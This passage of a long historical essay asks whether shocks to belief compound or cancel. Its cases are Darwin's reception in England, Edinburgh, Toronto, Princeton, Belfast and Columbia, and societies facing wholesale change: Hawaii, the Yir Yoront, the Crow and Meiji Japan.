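In the model, shocks do not make each other worse. The total is the sum of what is left of each shock, which is the additive baseline. A historian therefore cannot conclude that shocks compounded just because a society was overwhelmed, since they may only have come too close together. The sixteenth century could be such a case. Printing, the European discovery of America, Luther's protest, Copernicus's book of 1543 and the Latin translation of Sextus Empiricus in 1562 came on average 28 years apart, and the religious conflict alone took 131 years to reach the Peace of Westphalia.

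A large backlog also takes time to build. In the second row, sixteen years after the first shock and just after the fifth, the backlog is only 3.9, half its eventual peak. A society at that point might well think it was coping.

Nobody knows the real value of h, and it must differ from one shock to another. Surveys suggest a rough range if we make the crude assumption that everyone who has not accepted a change is the part still to be absorbed. The share of Americans who did not support same-sex marriage fell from 73% in 1996 to 29% in 2022, halving about every 20 years. Rosenfeld's figures give a halving time of about 25 years. So the fastest change in American opinion on record was about as fast as the slower absorption speed in the table. For creationist belief, Gallup's figures imply a halving time of roughly 170 years measured from 1982, or 70 measured from the peak in 1999. British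 scientists after 1859 changed their minds far more quickly, and they are the best evidence that h can be short for people with the training and the motive to examine a question.

The model leaves out a great deal:

- Real shocks differ in size and arrive irregularly, and several in one year would push the backlog well above the figure for evenly spaced ones.
- Shocks may compound, buffer, bundle or divert attention from one another.
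- A later discovery can make an earlier one irrelevant, so that nobody needs to finish absorbing it.
- Some shocks take effect late, as America seems to have done, and some absorption comes undone.
- The average conceals differences between groups. A profession may have absorbed a change that its clients have hardly heard of.
- The model has no breaking point. Real harm may be slight until the backlog reaches some level and then rise steeply.

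Its most doubtful assumption is that h stays the same however much there is to absorb. In the second row, the society ends up absorbing one shock every four years, ten times as much work as in the first row, because it has more to work on. People with limited attention may not manage that. Suppose instead that a society can absorb at most one shock every ten years. If shocks arrive every four years, then after forty years ten will have arrived and the society will have absorbed four. That leaves a backlog of six, which keeps growing without limit by about three shocks every twenty years.

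But h could also fall as shocks accumulate. People who have already revised one large belief may find the next easier to revise, or may have built schools, journals and courts that help with both. Whether practice or exhaustion has the larger effect probably depends on which shocks arrive and who has to deal with them, so pace cannot be the only factor.

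## What makes shocks combine or cancel: the reception of Darwin

Printing and the Reformation probably made each other more disruptive, while the Ottoman threat reduced fighting among Christians for a time. Neither effect is universal, so whether shocks combine or cancel must depend on something else. The reception of Darwin is the closest historical case to a controlled comparison, because the same theory met different rival shocks in different places, several of which shared a creed. The theory reached all of these places at about the same time, so pace is unlikely to explain why they reacted differently.

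### Two books in England

Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in November 1859. In March 1860 six clergymen and a layman published *Essays and Reviews*, a book of biblical criticism, the study of the Bible with the methods scholars use on other ancient texts. According to *The Mind of Victorian Orthodoxy* (Altholz, 1982), Rowland Williams denied that the Old Testament prophets had predicted the future, Baden Powell denied that miracles were possible, and Henry Wilson questioned whether damnation was eternal. Benjamin Jowett urged people to read the Bible "like any other book". Little of this was original, but it was new to most English readers.

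The controversy lasted four years, and library catalogues list about 140 printed replies. Opponents prosecuted Williams and Wilson in the church courts. When the two men won their final appeal in 1864, some 11,000 clergy signed a declaration that the whole Bible was inspired and that the punishment of the damned lasts for ever. Many critics believed that Christianity depended on the whole of scripture being true. One archdeacon wrote in 1862 that admitting a single doubt "undermines all certainty". Critics were also angry that most of the essayists were clergymen, and one remarked that an army officer who behaved like this would lose his commission.

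People at the time noticed that *Essays and Reviews* was drawing criticism away from the *Origin*. Richard Church, later dean of St Paul's, told the American botanist Asa Gray in 1861 that people would still be quarrelling over Darwin's book if *Essays and Reviews* had not started "a much greater row". The writer Leslie Stephen, a young man at the time, later regretted that this second quarrel had distracted people from the more important questions Darwin raised. Alvar Ellegård's survey of the Victorian press found that *Essays and Reviews* received more immediate coverage than the *Origin*.

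Even the famous June 1860 clash over evolution between the biologist Thomas Huxley and Bishop Samuel Wilberforce drew little public attention. Smith, in *The Huxley-Wilberforce "Debate" on Evolution, 30 June 1860*, attributes this mainly to limited press coverage. Wilberforce soon turned to the other book, attacking it in the *Quarterly Review* in January 1861 and sponsoring a volume of replies in 1862.

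This is diversion, and it is better supported than the claim that the Turks distracted Europeans from America. The timing of the two books was partly luck. The publisher first advertised *Essays and Reviews* for February 1859 and then for October, so the book was not planned as a response to Darwin.

It is harder to say whether the diversion amounted to buffering. If the row over the Bible made Darwin's smaller, and would have been just as large without him, then the two together caused less disruption than the additive baseline. Church's letter suggests this, but nobody can measure the row Darwin would have caused alone. The two rows were also partly bundled, since Powell's essay praised the *Origin* and Altholz notes that critics often accused the essayists of Darwinism, though only in passing.

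English readers had also met the idea of evolution before the *Origin*. Bowler (1992), in *Darwinism and Victorian Values*, points to *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, which the publisher Robert Chambers brought out anonymously in 1844. Chambers presented evolution as the gradual unfolding of God's plan. Conservative naturalists attacked the book, but by 1855 Powell was arguing that the laws God had imposed on nature were better evidence of his influence than miracles, and that such laws might produce new species. This preparation may have softened the reception of the *Origin* as much as the diversion did.

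If the diversion only postponed the trouble, attention to Darwin should have risen once the biblical controversy died down in 1864. Darwin did make more headlines in the 1870s. But *The Descent of Man*, published in 1871, dealt directly with human origins and would have attracted attention anyway.

### Evolution without natural selection

By the late 1860s most Victorians, including many with conservative opinions, accepted that species evolve. They were much less willing to accept Darwin's explanation, natural selection, which is a process with no goal. More creatures are born than can survive, they differ slightly from one another, and those with useful differences leave more offspring.

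Bowler argues that natural selection never became firmly established in this period, even among scientists. Huxley, its best-known defender, considered it an interesting suggestion but preferred to think that variation pushed species in fixed directions. He championed Darwin largely because evolution helped in a campaign to free science from the clergy. The philosopher Herbert Spencer relied mainly on an older theory, in which animals improve themselves by effort and pass on the improvements. Some Protestants liked this theory because it resembled their belief in hard work and thrift. The anatomist Richard Owen accepted evolution as the working out of built-in trends.

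According to Bowler, evolution succeeded because people could adapt it to so many purposes. They mostly absorbed it by fitting it into old categories, much as scholars had done with America. The belief that nature has a purpose, on which most other beliefs depended, survived. Biologists did not generally accept natural selection until they combined it with genetics in the 1920s and 1930s. The calm of the late 1860s is therefore evidence that Victorians had absorbed a purposeful version of evolution, which was a milder shock than the theory in Darwin's book.

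The same distinction affects any comparison between places, because people who "accepted" and "rejected" Darwin were often judging different claims.

### Five Presbyterian communities

The geographer David Livingstone wrote a book comparing how five communities of Scottish Presbyterian heritage responded to Darwin. They were in Edinburgh, Belfast, Toronto, Princeton in New Jersey, and Columbia in South Carolina, and he discussed all but Toronto in his Gifford Lectures, *Dealing with Darwin* (2014). All five subscribed to the Westminster Confession, a seventeenth-century statement of Calvinist doctrine, as he explains in Christian History Institute's *Darwin on tour*. If creed alone determined how people received evolution, the five communities should have agreed.

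Presbyterians in three cities responded differently to Darwin in 1874. In Princeton, the theologian Charles Hodge argued in *What Is Darwinism?* that Darwinism was atheism because it left out divine purpose. In Edinburgh, Robert Rainy, the new principal of the Free Church of Scotland's college, told students that it mattered little to theology whether the human body had developed from lower animals. In Belfast, the speaker who opened the year at the Presbyterian college warned that Darwin's theory would lead to godlessness and social collapse.

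| Place | Rival shock | Who presented the theory | What else was at stake | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | Historical study of the Bible by William Robertson Smith | Rainy and other Free Church theologians | How far scholars could question scripture | Mostly accepted, after early opposition |
| Toronto | None of comparable force | Theologians at Knox College | Progress and practical knowledge in a new country | Theologians welcomed it; most scientists ignored or doubted it |
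| Princeton | Naturalism, the view that nature needs no God | James McCosh for, Hodge against | Divine purpose in nature | Cautious acceptance of evolution with a purpose |
| Belfast | Materialism, the view that matter is all there is | The physicist John Tyndall, a visiting speaker | Control of colleges and rivalry with Catholics | Muted in the 1860s, hostile after 1874, calmer by 1902 |
| Columbia | Challenges to a literal Bible, after the defeat of slavery | James Woodrow, a professor at the seminary | The biblical case for slavery and segregation | Rejected; Woodrow lost his post in 1886 |

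Edinburgh's theologians were far more worried about Smith, a scholar in their own church, than about Darwin. Smith studied the prehistoric origins of sacrifice and thought the Eucharist might come from ancient cannibalism. Livingstone says Darwin "seemed pretty tame" by comparison. Some theologians used evolution to support beliefs they already held, such as the unity of the human race.

But Edinburgh was less united than the table suggests. John Duns, who taught natural science at Rainy's own college, wrote one of the earliest and harshest reviews of the *Origin*. According to *Natural Selection at New College*, he thought even *Vestiges* dishonoured God less than the *Origin* did, and he attacked evolution for the rest of his career.

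In Toronto the usual roles were reversed. Scientists preferred practical work and complained that Darwin had too little evidence, while the theologians at Knox College already believed in progress and fitted evolution into that belief. *Dealing with Darwin* (British Society for Literature and Science, 2016), a review of Livingstone's book, describes their tone as free of animosity.

Princeton's seminary, where Hodge taught, and the nearby college, where the Scottish philosopher McCosh became president in 1868, disagreed about evolution. McCosh accepted evolution as God's way of working but denied that natural selection could explain life, consciousness or morality. The two men's positions were closer than they sounded, because Hodge was condemning a theory without purpose and McCosh saw purpose in evolution. Their successors at both institutions waited for stronger evidence and meanwhile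 worked out what evolution would mean for theology if it proved true.

Columbia was the most hostile. Before the Civil War, southern Presbyterians had based their strongest defence of slavery on a literal reading of the Bible, and they later defended segregation the same way. Another review of the book, Ayala's *Dealing with Darwin*, adds that Woodrow was thoroughly orthodox and believed God had inspired every word of scripture. He argued that evolution described only how God had made living things, but the seminary still dismissed him. His opponents feared that reading the story of Adam figuratively would weaken the literal reading of the Bible on which their social order depended.

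They also mistakenly thought evolution implied that the human races were separate species with separate origins. Darwin held that all humans share common ancestors. People can therefore bundle a theory with a claim it contradicts.

### Belfast before and after Tyndall

Belfast provides the best evidence because it allows us to compare one community over time. Irish Presbyterians reacted quietly to Darwin in the 1860s. Holmes and Livingstone (2021) report in *Creation, Evolution, and "The New Cosmic Philosophy"* that most accepted evolution but rejected the materialism that some writers drew from it.

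On 19 August 1874 Tyndall gave the presidential address to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Belfast. He traced the history of the theory that everything consists of atoms, praised Darwin, and said that matter contained "the promise and potency of all terrestrial life". He announced that scientists would take "the entire domain of cosmological theory" from theology.

Lightman's *On Tyndall's Belfast Address, 1874* shows that Tyndall rejected materialism as a complete philosophy and left religion a place in poetry and emotion. Critics quoted his line about matter without these qualifications. Three days after the speech, The Spectator's *Professor Tyndall's Address* called it splendid but described its "dreary conclusion" as the discovery that the Unknowable is matter.

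That winter Belfast's Presbyterian leaders organised a series of lectures in reply. The title page of one lecture, *Science and Revelation* by the biblical scholar Josias Porter, describes it as a review of the theories of "Tyndall, Huxley, Darwin, & Herbert Spencer", as if they formed one system. Porter accepted Darwin's facts but denied that they proved humans had descended from apes. In a paper read in 1883 and printed in the *Journal of the Transactions of the Victoria Institute*, he recalled that Tyndall's speech had "more or less affected" a third of the students in a college of nearly six hundred. Porter was not a neutral witness, and he did not say whether the speech had persuaded the students or upset them.

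The speech also affected a local dispute over state colleges open to every denomination, which Presbyterians supported and the Catholic bishops condemned as godless. A famous scientist seeming to preach atheism in Belfast made those colleges harder to defend, at a time when Ulster Protestants already felt besieged by Catholics.

The hostility did not last. William Todd Martin, a minister who had given one of the winter lectures, published *The Evolution Hypothesis* in 1887. He thought it unquestionable that many species had arisen by natural processes, and saw no need to suppose that each began with its own first pair. But he objected to Spencer's attempt to explain everything by evolution, including mind and morals. When the British Association returned to Belfast in 1902, Martin was glad that both sides had become less aggressive. It had taken him and others about 28 years to separate evolution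 from materialism again.

The change after 1874 is good evidence that bundling can make a community more hostile to an idea it had been willing to tolerate. The theory had not changed, and people had had fifteen years to get used to it. But the episode doesn't prove that the two shocks compounded. A speech that claimed cosmology for scientists would have angered the clergy even if it had never mentioned Darwin, so their anger may have been no greater than the additive baseline.

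Tyndall didn't invent the connection either. John Leebody, a Presbyterian professor in Londonderry, had published articles on evolution and on "modern materialism" in 1872 (cited in the notes to Holmes 2008, *Presbyterians and science in the north of Ireland before 1874*). *The Descent of Man* had by then also made the question of human ancestry harder to avoid. Both may have worsened the reaction to Tyndall's speech.

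### Four possible conditions

The cases suggest that four conditions might determine whether shocks combine or cancel: bundling, diversion, a threat to a group's standing, and trusted local interpreters.

Supporters and opponents of a new idea both bundle it with other things, and the effect depends on what they join it to. Tyndall joined evolution to a campaign for scientific authority. Lightman describes how some of Darwin's critics associated him with the scandalous poet Algernon Swinburne. At Knox College, theologians bundled evolution with progress, which made it more welcome.

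The evidence for diversion is firm in England but weaker in Edinburgh, where the dates don't fit. The main quarrel began with Smith's article on the Bible for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, which appeared in December 1875, about a year after Rainy's lecture, so it cannot explain why Rainy was so relaxed about evolution in 1874. The quarrel may have kept conservatives busy afterwards, until Smith lost his professorship in 1881. Williams (2023), in *Historicism vs. Darwinism*, argues that the historical study of ideas was also a greater challenge than Darwinism to some American evangelicals. That would have made diversion possible in the United States, but a greater worry does not always distract people from a lesser one.

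A group's standing was under threat in both of the most hostile places. This threat may also explain why the effects of Tyndall's speech differed so much from place to place. Magazines throughout Britain, including one in Edinburgh, attacked the speech, yet Rainy gave his conciliatory lecture only a few months later. People in Edinburgh had heard the same argument joining evolution to materialism, but they had less to lose from it. This suggests that bundling does the most damage when it also threatens a community's position.

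The evidence for trusted interpreters is mixed. Rainy, McCosh and the Knox College theologians were respected insiders, and evolution fared well where they presented it. Tyndall was an Irish Protestant by birth, but in Belfast he was plainly an opponent of the clergy. But Woodrow was as trusted an insider as Columbia could have had, and that didn't save him. *Essays and Reviews* was written mostly by clergymen, and it caused a greater row than Darwin did partly for that reason. McCosh had taught most of Belfast's Presbyterian ministers before he left for Princeton, yet many of them turned against evolution in 1874. An insider can offer people a way to accept an idea, but people who feel under attack may see the insider as a traitor.

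It is still unclear why a rival shock sometimes diverts attention and sometimes leads to bundling. People may bundle two ideas when they think conceding one would force them to concede the other. A theologian in Edinburgh could accept animal ancestors without accepting Smith's account of sacrifice, but a Presbyterian in Columbia could not easily read Genesis figuratively while insisting that the passages on slavery were literal. England fits this explanation less well. Both books cast doubt on a literal Genesis, and one of the essays in the second book dealt with that subject, but the second book still mostly distracted people from the first.

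### Weaknesses of the comparison

Five communities are too few to separate the effects of four conditions. If each condition is either present or absent, there are sixteen possible combinations. Belfast and Columbia had both bundling and a threat to the group's standing, so the final outcomes alone cannot show which mattered more. Princeton helps a little, because less was at stake there and Hodge's view, which bundled Darwin with atheism, did not prevail. But McCosh's influence at Princeton could also explain that.

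Evolution also required fewer changes of belief from many of Edinburgh's scientists and theologians, who had accepted an ancient Earth by the 1840s and read the creation story figuratively. This probably helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Porter also rejected a literal reading of the seven days of creation in his 1883 paper and still opposed evolution.

There is also a danger of explaining the outcomes with hindsight, since every community has some worry that a historian can connect to Darwin. If Edinburgh had rejected evolution, historians could have pointed to the Free Church, which had broken away from the Church of Scotland only in 1843 and set up its chair of natural science in 1845, amid alarm over *Vestiges*. Livingstone divides the places into "flash points", where Darwin touched a sensitive issue, and "trading zones", where people could discuss him. These descriptions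 are useful but nearly circular, since the best sign that an issue was sensitive is that people reacted strongly.

Better evidence is possible, and much of it probably survives in newspapers and sermons:

- Weekly counts of English press coverage from 1859 to 1865 would test diversion. Coverage of Darwin should fall when coverage of *Essays and Reviews* rises, and recover when it drops.
- Belfast and Edinburgh newspapers from before and after August 1874 would test bundling. If bundling caused the hostility, the articles that became more hostile should mostly be those that linked evolution to materialism. If a threat to standing was also necessary, this should have happened much more in Belfast.
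- A larger sample could include Presbyterian settlements in Nova Scotia, Australia and New Zealand. One group of historians would rate each place's local conflicts from records made before 1859, and another would rate its response to Darwin without seeing those ratings.

The most informative communities would be those with only one of the two main conditions. If a secure community stayed calm when evolution was presented as materialism, that would suggest that bundling the two does little harm by itself. Threat alone would seem to be enough to cause rejection if a threatened community rejected evolution even when it was presented without materialism.

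## Whether societies can survive change on every front at once

Presbyterians in Belfast argued about Darwin while their farms, courts and churches carried on much as before. Hawaiians, the Yir Yoront of Australia, the Crow of Montana and the Japanese had no such stability, because some combination of their religion, tools, livelihood and political order changed within about a generation.

Whether a society survived depends on what one counts as survival. Its population can recover after its religion has gone, and its beliefs can outlast its way of life.

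### Hawaii ends its sacred law

The kapu system was a set of sacred prohibitions that regulated Hawaiian life and upheld the rank of chiefs and priests. Men and women had to eat apart, for example, and women could not eat pork. King Kamehameha I, who had united the islands, executed people who broke the rules.

Kamehameha died on 8 May 1819. By custom, people broke the kapu freely while they mourned a king, and the heir then restored it. In *Overview of Hawaiian History*, Rhodes and Greene describe how the new king, Liholiho, put off restoring it for months. Kaʻahumanu, his father's favourite wife, had declared herself co-ruler and wanted to abolish it. In November Liholiho, who had been drinking to calm his nerves, sat down at the women's table at a feast and ate. He then ordered the destruction of the temples and their images, with the support of the high priest, Hewahewa.

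Liholiho's cousin Kekuaokalani, guardian of the royal war god, led the priests and chiefs who objected, and died in battle that December. In *Creative Performance and Social Change*, Scaletta counts seven months from the old king's death to the end of the civil war. Liholiho did not admit the first Protestant missionaries until 1820, and did so tentatively, according to the National Park Service's *Liholiho (Kamehameha II)*.

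Hawaiians had much longer than seven months to prepare. Captain Cook reached the islands in 1778, and for the next forty years people watched foreigners ignore the kapu without coming to harm. Some secretly broke it themselves. Hawaiians also had some idea that the Society Islands had given up a similar system.

It is less obvious why rulers would abolish a religion that justified their own rank. Rhodes and Greene review several explanations. The anthropologist William Davenport thought the government was responding to a crisis. Chiefs were buying foreign goods without restraint, and commoners were cutting sandalwood to pay for them instead of growing food. Priests took labour and produce that the king needed, and could weaken a ruler by reading the omens against him. Guns had given the king power that did not depend on the gods. Another anthropologist, Malcolm Webb, saw the abolition as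 a normal step in the growth of a state.

Scaletta objects that theories like Webb's treat people as if a cultural law controlled them, and overlook how skilfully Kaʻahumanu used the period of mourning. The explanations are compatible, because trade and guns had made the old religion less useful to the rulers, and custom gave them a time when everyone was already breaking the rules.

The change was also shallower than the burning of the temples suggests. Most Hawaiians still believed in ancestral spirits and lesser gods such as Pele, and many kept their household gods. Some hid images in caves, where searchers a few years later found more than a hundred in one place.

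The Hawaiian kingdom adopted a written constitution in 1840 and lasted until 1893, but its people suffered terribly. Liholiho and his queen died of measles in London in 1824. Missionaries counted about 130,000 people in the islands in the early 1830s, and the 1853 census found about 71,000 Hawaiians. *The Dread Taboo, Human Sacrifice, and Pearl Harbor* (Herman, 1996) treats the end of the kapu as one stage in the transfer of power from Hawaiians to Euro-Americans.

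### Steel axes and the Yir Yoront

Between 1933 and 1935, the anthropologist Lauriston Sharp worked among Aboriginal groups who still lived on their own land on Australia's western Cape York Peninsula. His 1952 paper, *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians*, became a standard account of how one new tool can ruin a society.

Older Yir Yoront men owned the stone axes, whose heads they got through trading partners to the south. Women and young men had to ask to borrow an axe, which reinforced the older men's authority. Missionaries, who had opened a station in the area in 1915, then gave steel axes to women and young men as well. Some older men began borrowing axes from them, and the older men's trading partnerships lost much of their purpose.

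Sharp thought the damage to belief would be worse. Each clan had totems, which were animals, objects and activities that its myths connected with its land. The myths were supposed to explain where everything came from, but they didn't account for the steel axe or the many other imported goods. Sharp predicted that the people would give up their totemic beliefs altogether, because the axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system".

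The prediction failed. In *Goods and Gods*, the anthropologist John Taylor reports on fieldwork that began in 1968 at Edward River, a mission settlement founded three years after Sharp left. By then, the mission had baptised some 270 people, but adults and children could still name their main totems, and men still owned the axes.

People had made small changes to their myths, beliefs and customs to accommodate what was new. In one myth, two brothers set fire to a large hut full of sleeping people. Someone had apparently added a few sentences in which those who jumped out first, unburnt, became white people, and those with worse burns became the ancestors of other peoples. The Christian God merged with Poonchr, a creator who lived in the sky. Missionaries forbade people to leave their dead exposed in the bush, so the community developed a new ceremony to make a dead person's house fit to live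 in again.

Sharp had recorded more than 220 totems for one clan of about 40 people. John Taylor calculates that if the other clans had as many, the totems would have covered some 5,000 things. A system that tried to explain everything might well fail when it met something new, but nobody at Edward River expected one clan, or even one people, to know every story. Europeans presumably had stories for their own goods. People said "We don't have the story for that thing" when alcohol caused trouble.

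Only some of the Yir Yoront lived at Edward River, a mixed community, and most of the others lived 65 km to the south. But Sharp had also studied other groups who moved to Edward River, and his prediction applied equally to them.

These beliefs survived, but they didn't keep people safe. John Taylor also found widespread alcohol abuse, neglect of children and old people, and fighting that quite often ended in homicide. Tradition had no remedy for these problems, and one lay preacher looked to the church for help. Sharp may therefore have been right that the society was in serious trouble but wrong about the cause.

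### The Crow after the buffalo

The Crow lived by hunting buffalo in what is now southern Montana and northern Wyoming, and defended their hunting grounds against other tribes. In the 1870s they sided with the United States army against the Sioux. By 1883 the last wild herds were gone and the Crow were settling on a reservation, where they could neither hunt buffalo nor go to war.

In the late 1920s their chief, Plenty Coups, told the writer Frank Linderman his life story. He said that when the buffalo went away his people's hearts fell to the ground, and that "after this nothing happened." The philosopher Jonathan Lear built *Radical Hope* (2006) around those four words.

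Lear takes them almost literally, as the philosopher Charles Taylor explains in a review in The New York Review of Books. Crow men won honour by counting coups, which meant performing certain feats of bravery, such as planting a stick in front of the enemy and defending it to the death. On the reservation this was forbidden, but it had also stopped making sense. Lear compares two reasons someone might be unable to order a buffalo burger. If the last buffalo is dead, the customer can still order something else, but if restaurants no longer exist, it is impossible to order anything.

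Because almost everything in Crow life prepared people for hunting and war, little was left that counted as an achievement. Fathers had no skills to pass on that would make their sons warriors. One woman said she was trying to live a life she did not understand.

Plenty Coups found an answer to this in a dream he had as a boy. In it the buffalo disappeared and a storm felled every tree except the home of the chickadee, a small bird that learns by listening to others. He and the elders took it to mean that the old life would end but the Crow could survive if they watched and learned. Lear calls his attitude radical hope, a belief that something good will come even though one lacks the concepts to say what.

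Plenty Coups took up farming, urged young people to study, and went to Washington with delegations that fought to keep Crow land. The tribe kept a large reservation, though it has shrunk from about 8 million acres under the treaty of 1868 to about 2.3 million. Sitting Bull, the Sioux leader, thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government at all. Lear declines to judge between them, but Charles Taylor thinks Lear's book shows that Plenty Coups saw the situation more clearly.

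A single remark is weak evidence for a theory of how cultures die. In the University of Notre Dame's *Radical Hope Retrospective*, Lear says he does not know what Plenty Coups meant, and was asking what he might have meant if he was trying to say something true. The Christian Century's *Radical Hope* quotes Plenty Coups as saying of his later years, "You know that part of my life as well as I do." He may simply have thought Linderman did not need to hear about them, or he may have been grieving.

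It took the Crow about a century to find a new use for the concept of counting coups. The Crow curator Nina Sanders organised an exhibition at Chicago's Field Museum after a year of arguments about how to run it, and a tribal leader told her, to Lear's delight, that she had counted coups.

### Reform and revolt in Meiji Japan

American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, and the treaties that followed gave foreigners legal privileges and limited Japan's control of its tariffs. In 1868 samurai from two powerful domains overthrew the shogun, the military ruler, in the name of the fifteen-year-old emperor Meiji.

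The new leaders then changed almost everything, but they did it in stages:

- In 1871 they replaced the lords' domains with prefectures, and sent about half of the top leadership abroad for nearly two years to study other countries.
- In 1872 they announced a national school system and opened the first railway.
- In 1873 they introduced conscription, a new land tax and the Western calendar, and took down the public notices that banned Christianity.
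- In 1876 they forbade most samurai to wear swords and converted their stipends into government bonds.
- In 1889 the emperor granted a constitution with an elected lower house.

The samurai lost their privileges in stages. From 1871 they could leave their swords at home, and from 1873 they could exchange their stipends for a lump sum. The government later made both changes compulsory. The former lords received generous incomes and, later, titles.

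Many people resisted anyway. Farmers rioted against conscription, schools and the land tax. In 1876 nearly 200 samurai in Kumamoto, who rejected firearms as foreign, attacked the garrison with swords and spears. The next year Saigō Takamori, one of the leaders of 1868, joined a rebellion of some 30,000 men in Satsuma. A largely conscript army defeated them after seven months. The government had cut the land tax just before the revolt, partly to calm the countryside.

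The leaders presented all this as a return to ancient imperial rule, and at first even revived old names for government offices. This made drastic change look respectable, but the reforms also had victims. After the government separated Shinto from Buddhism in 1868, local officials and crowds destroyed thousands of Buddhist temples. The Japanese chose and managed their reforms, but imposed them by conquest on the Ainu, the indigenous people of Hokkaido in the north. The state took Ainu land and restricted their hunting and fishing.

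By 1900 Japan had kept its independence, enrolled most of its children in school, and renegotiated the worst of the treaties. The cult of the emperor also helped justify later wars, which ended in defeat in 1945.

### New religions and the rebuilding of meaning

The anthropologist Anthony Wallace offered a general account of how societies recover from collapse. FoAM's *Revitalization Movements* quotes the 1956 paper in which he defined a revitalization movement as an organised, conscious effort "to construct a more satisfying culture". Wallace thought each person carries a mental map of the self, society and nature, which he called a mazeway. People come under severe stress when they can no longer use this map to work out how to get what they need.

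Wallace divided the process into five stages, which Glazier summarises in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*. The Seneca of what is now New York State, whose prophet Handsome Lake was one of Wallace's main examples, illustrate them well:

1. In the steady state, existing customs meet most people's needs. The Seneca farmed, hunted and fought over a large territory.
2. In the period of individual stress, those customs begin to fail. An American army burned Seneca towns in 1779.
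3. In the period of cultural distortion, people turn to drink, feuding or apathy. By the late 1790s the Seneca had sold most of their land and lived on small reservations.
4. In the period of revitalization, somebody works out a new mazeway, often in a vision, and wins followers. Handsome Lake fell gravely ill in 1799 after years of heavy drinking, and had visions that told the Seneca to give up alcohol and keep their main ceremonies. He also encouraged men to farm, which had been women's work.
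5. A new steady state follows if the movement succeeds. Some Seneca and their neighbours still practise Handsome Lake's religion.

Such movements can also make things much worse. In 1856 and 1857 many Xhosa in southern Africa, whose herds were already dying of disease, killed their cattle and destroyed their grain because a young prophet promised that the dead would return. Tens of thousands starved. In 1890 the Ghost Dance, which promised the return of the buffalo, alarmed American officials, and soldiers killed more than 250 Lakota at Wounded Knee. Wallace's theory describes recovery well but is little help in predicting it, because failed prophets leave fewer traces and "stress" is easy to find in hindsight.

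It only partly fits the four cases. Plenty Coups's dream gave people a new way to understand their world that drew on old ideas, though it founded no religion. Hawaii's rulers destroyed a religion without having another to replace it. At Edward River, people made many small adjustments and needed no prophet.

In *New Lives for Old* (1956), the anthropologist Margaret Mead argued that people may find a quick and complete change easier than a partial one, because the new habits fit together and old ones do not pull them back. She had studied the Manus people of the Admiralty Islands, north of New Guinea, in 1928 and returned in 1953. Between her visits, more than a million American servicemen passed through during the Second World War, and a local leader named Paliau then persuaded many villages to reorganise their houses, government and religion. But the Manus wanted the change, and it included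 a short-lived cult in which some people destroyed their property while they waited for ships full of goods.

### What separates the outcomes

| People | Who set the pace | What lasted | How people made sense of the new | Losses from outside | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaiians | Their rulers for religion, outsiders for trade and disease | The monarchy, until 1893 | Customary breaking of the kapu, later Christianity | Severe epidemics, later annexation | Religion replaced, population collapsed |
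| Yir Yoront and neighbours | Mostly missionaries and the state | Clans, marriage rules | New and amended myths | Loss of self-government | Beliefs survived, with much violence and drinking |
| Crow | The US government | The tribe and part of its land | A dream, later a new meaning for coups | Loss of the buffalo and most land | Old way of life ended, the people survived |
| Japanese | Their own government, under foreign pressure | The throne, officials, schools | "Restoration" of imperial rule | Unequal treaties, no occupation | Independence and rapid growth, after revolts |

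Japan benefited most clearly from controlling the pace of change. Its government could delay a measure, offer compensation or cut a tax when resistance grew. Kaʻahumanu chose her moment with equal skill, but she could not slow the arrival of measles. Controlling the pace of one change therefore does little good if no one can control the most damaging one.

Surviving institutions gave people a way to act together. Japan had experienced officials and, by the sociologist Ronald Dore's estimate, schooled about 40% of boys and 10% of girls before 1868. The Crow kept recognised leaders who could argue in Washington for land. Hawaii also kept its government, so institutions alone were not enough.

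Ideas that make sense of what is new seem the easiest of the three to produce. People in all four places found some, even after terrible losses, which is why Sharp's prediction failed. These ideas also seem to protect people the least. For example, explaining where white people came from did not limit the supply of alcohol.

### Disease, conquest and dispossession

The comparison is seriously flawed because Japan differed from the other three in far more than its reforms. Smallpox had circulated there for about a thousand years, so most adults were immune and contact with Europeans caused no comparable loss of life. Cholera killed about 100,000 of Japan's roughly 36 million people in 1879. No foreign army occupied the country and no settlers took its farmland. Comparing Japan with Hawaii or the Crow therefore cannot separate the effect of how people handled new ideas from the effects of disease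 and lost land.

In *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (2023), the economists Feir, Gillezeau and Jones separate out one part of the damage by comparing Native American nations that had depended on the bison with nations that never had. Both groups lived through conquest and confinement to reservations, so differences between them are more likely to reflect the loss of the herds.

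Bison-reliant peoples had been among the tallest in the world. Measurements of nearly 9,000 people, taken between 1889 and 1903, show that the generations born after the slaughter lost 2 to 3 centimetres of height relative to other nations, which eliminated their advantage. By the early twentieth century, their child mortality was 16 percentage points higher. Their income per person is still about 25% lower, and differences in war, railways, white settlement or the timing of land losses do not explain the gap.

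Bison nations with better access to credit in 1870 recovered more, because some of their members could move or enter new occupations. Both were very hard for most people, who generally needed an official's permission to leave the reservation. The government supported farming but often obstructed cattle ranching, which would have suited their skills better.

These findings suggest that hunger, poverty and confinement explain a good deal of what Lear describes as a loss of meaning. The same nations lost their livelihood and the centre of their way of life at once, though, so the income gap could reflect both losses. But access to credit made more difference than we would expect if despair were the whole explanation.

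The size of the population loss and even the order of events are uncertain. Early estimates put the loss on the Plains between 1774 and 1839 at 50% to 60%, while a later one puts it near 20%. Some historians think the worst epidemics came only after the bison had gone, when starving people had little resistance to disease. In that case, hunger and infection compounded each other regardless of what people believed.

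Plains peoples had earlier absorbed another enormous change, the arrival of the horse. Horses spread north from Spanish territory in the seventeenth century and made hunting so much easier that some farming peoples took up the bison hunt. They also brought people into contact with traders, who spread disease, but no occupying government came with them, and they added to what people could do. The way of life that Plenty Coups mourned came partly from this earlier shock.

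### Thirty thousand years of population downturns

The broadest evidence that people can learn to withstand repeated shocks comes from archaeology. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examined 16 regions from the Arctic to the tropics over 30,000 years. It found that populations that went through downturns more often held up better in later ones and recovered more fully.

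There are no censuses from prehistory, so Riris and colleagues used radiocarbon dates to estimate changes in population. A larger population leaves more hearths, bones and seeds for archaeologists to date, so the number of dates from a period is a rough index of how many people were active then. The researchers fitted a growth curve to each region's index and found 154 downturns, which they defined as periods when the index fell significantly below the curve.

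For each downturn, let b be the index at the start, x its lowest point and e its value at the end. The two measures are then

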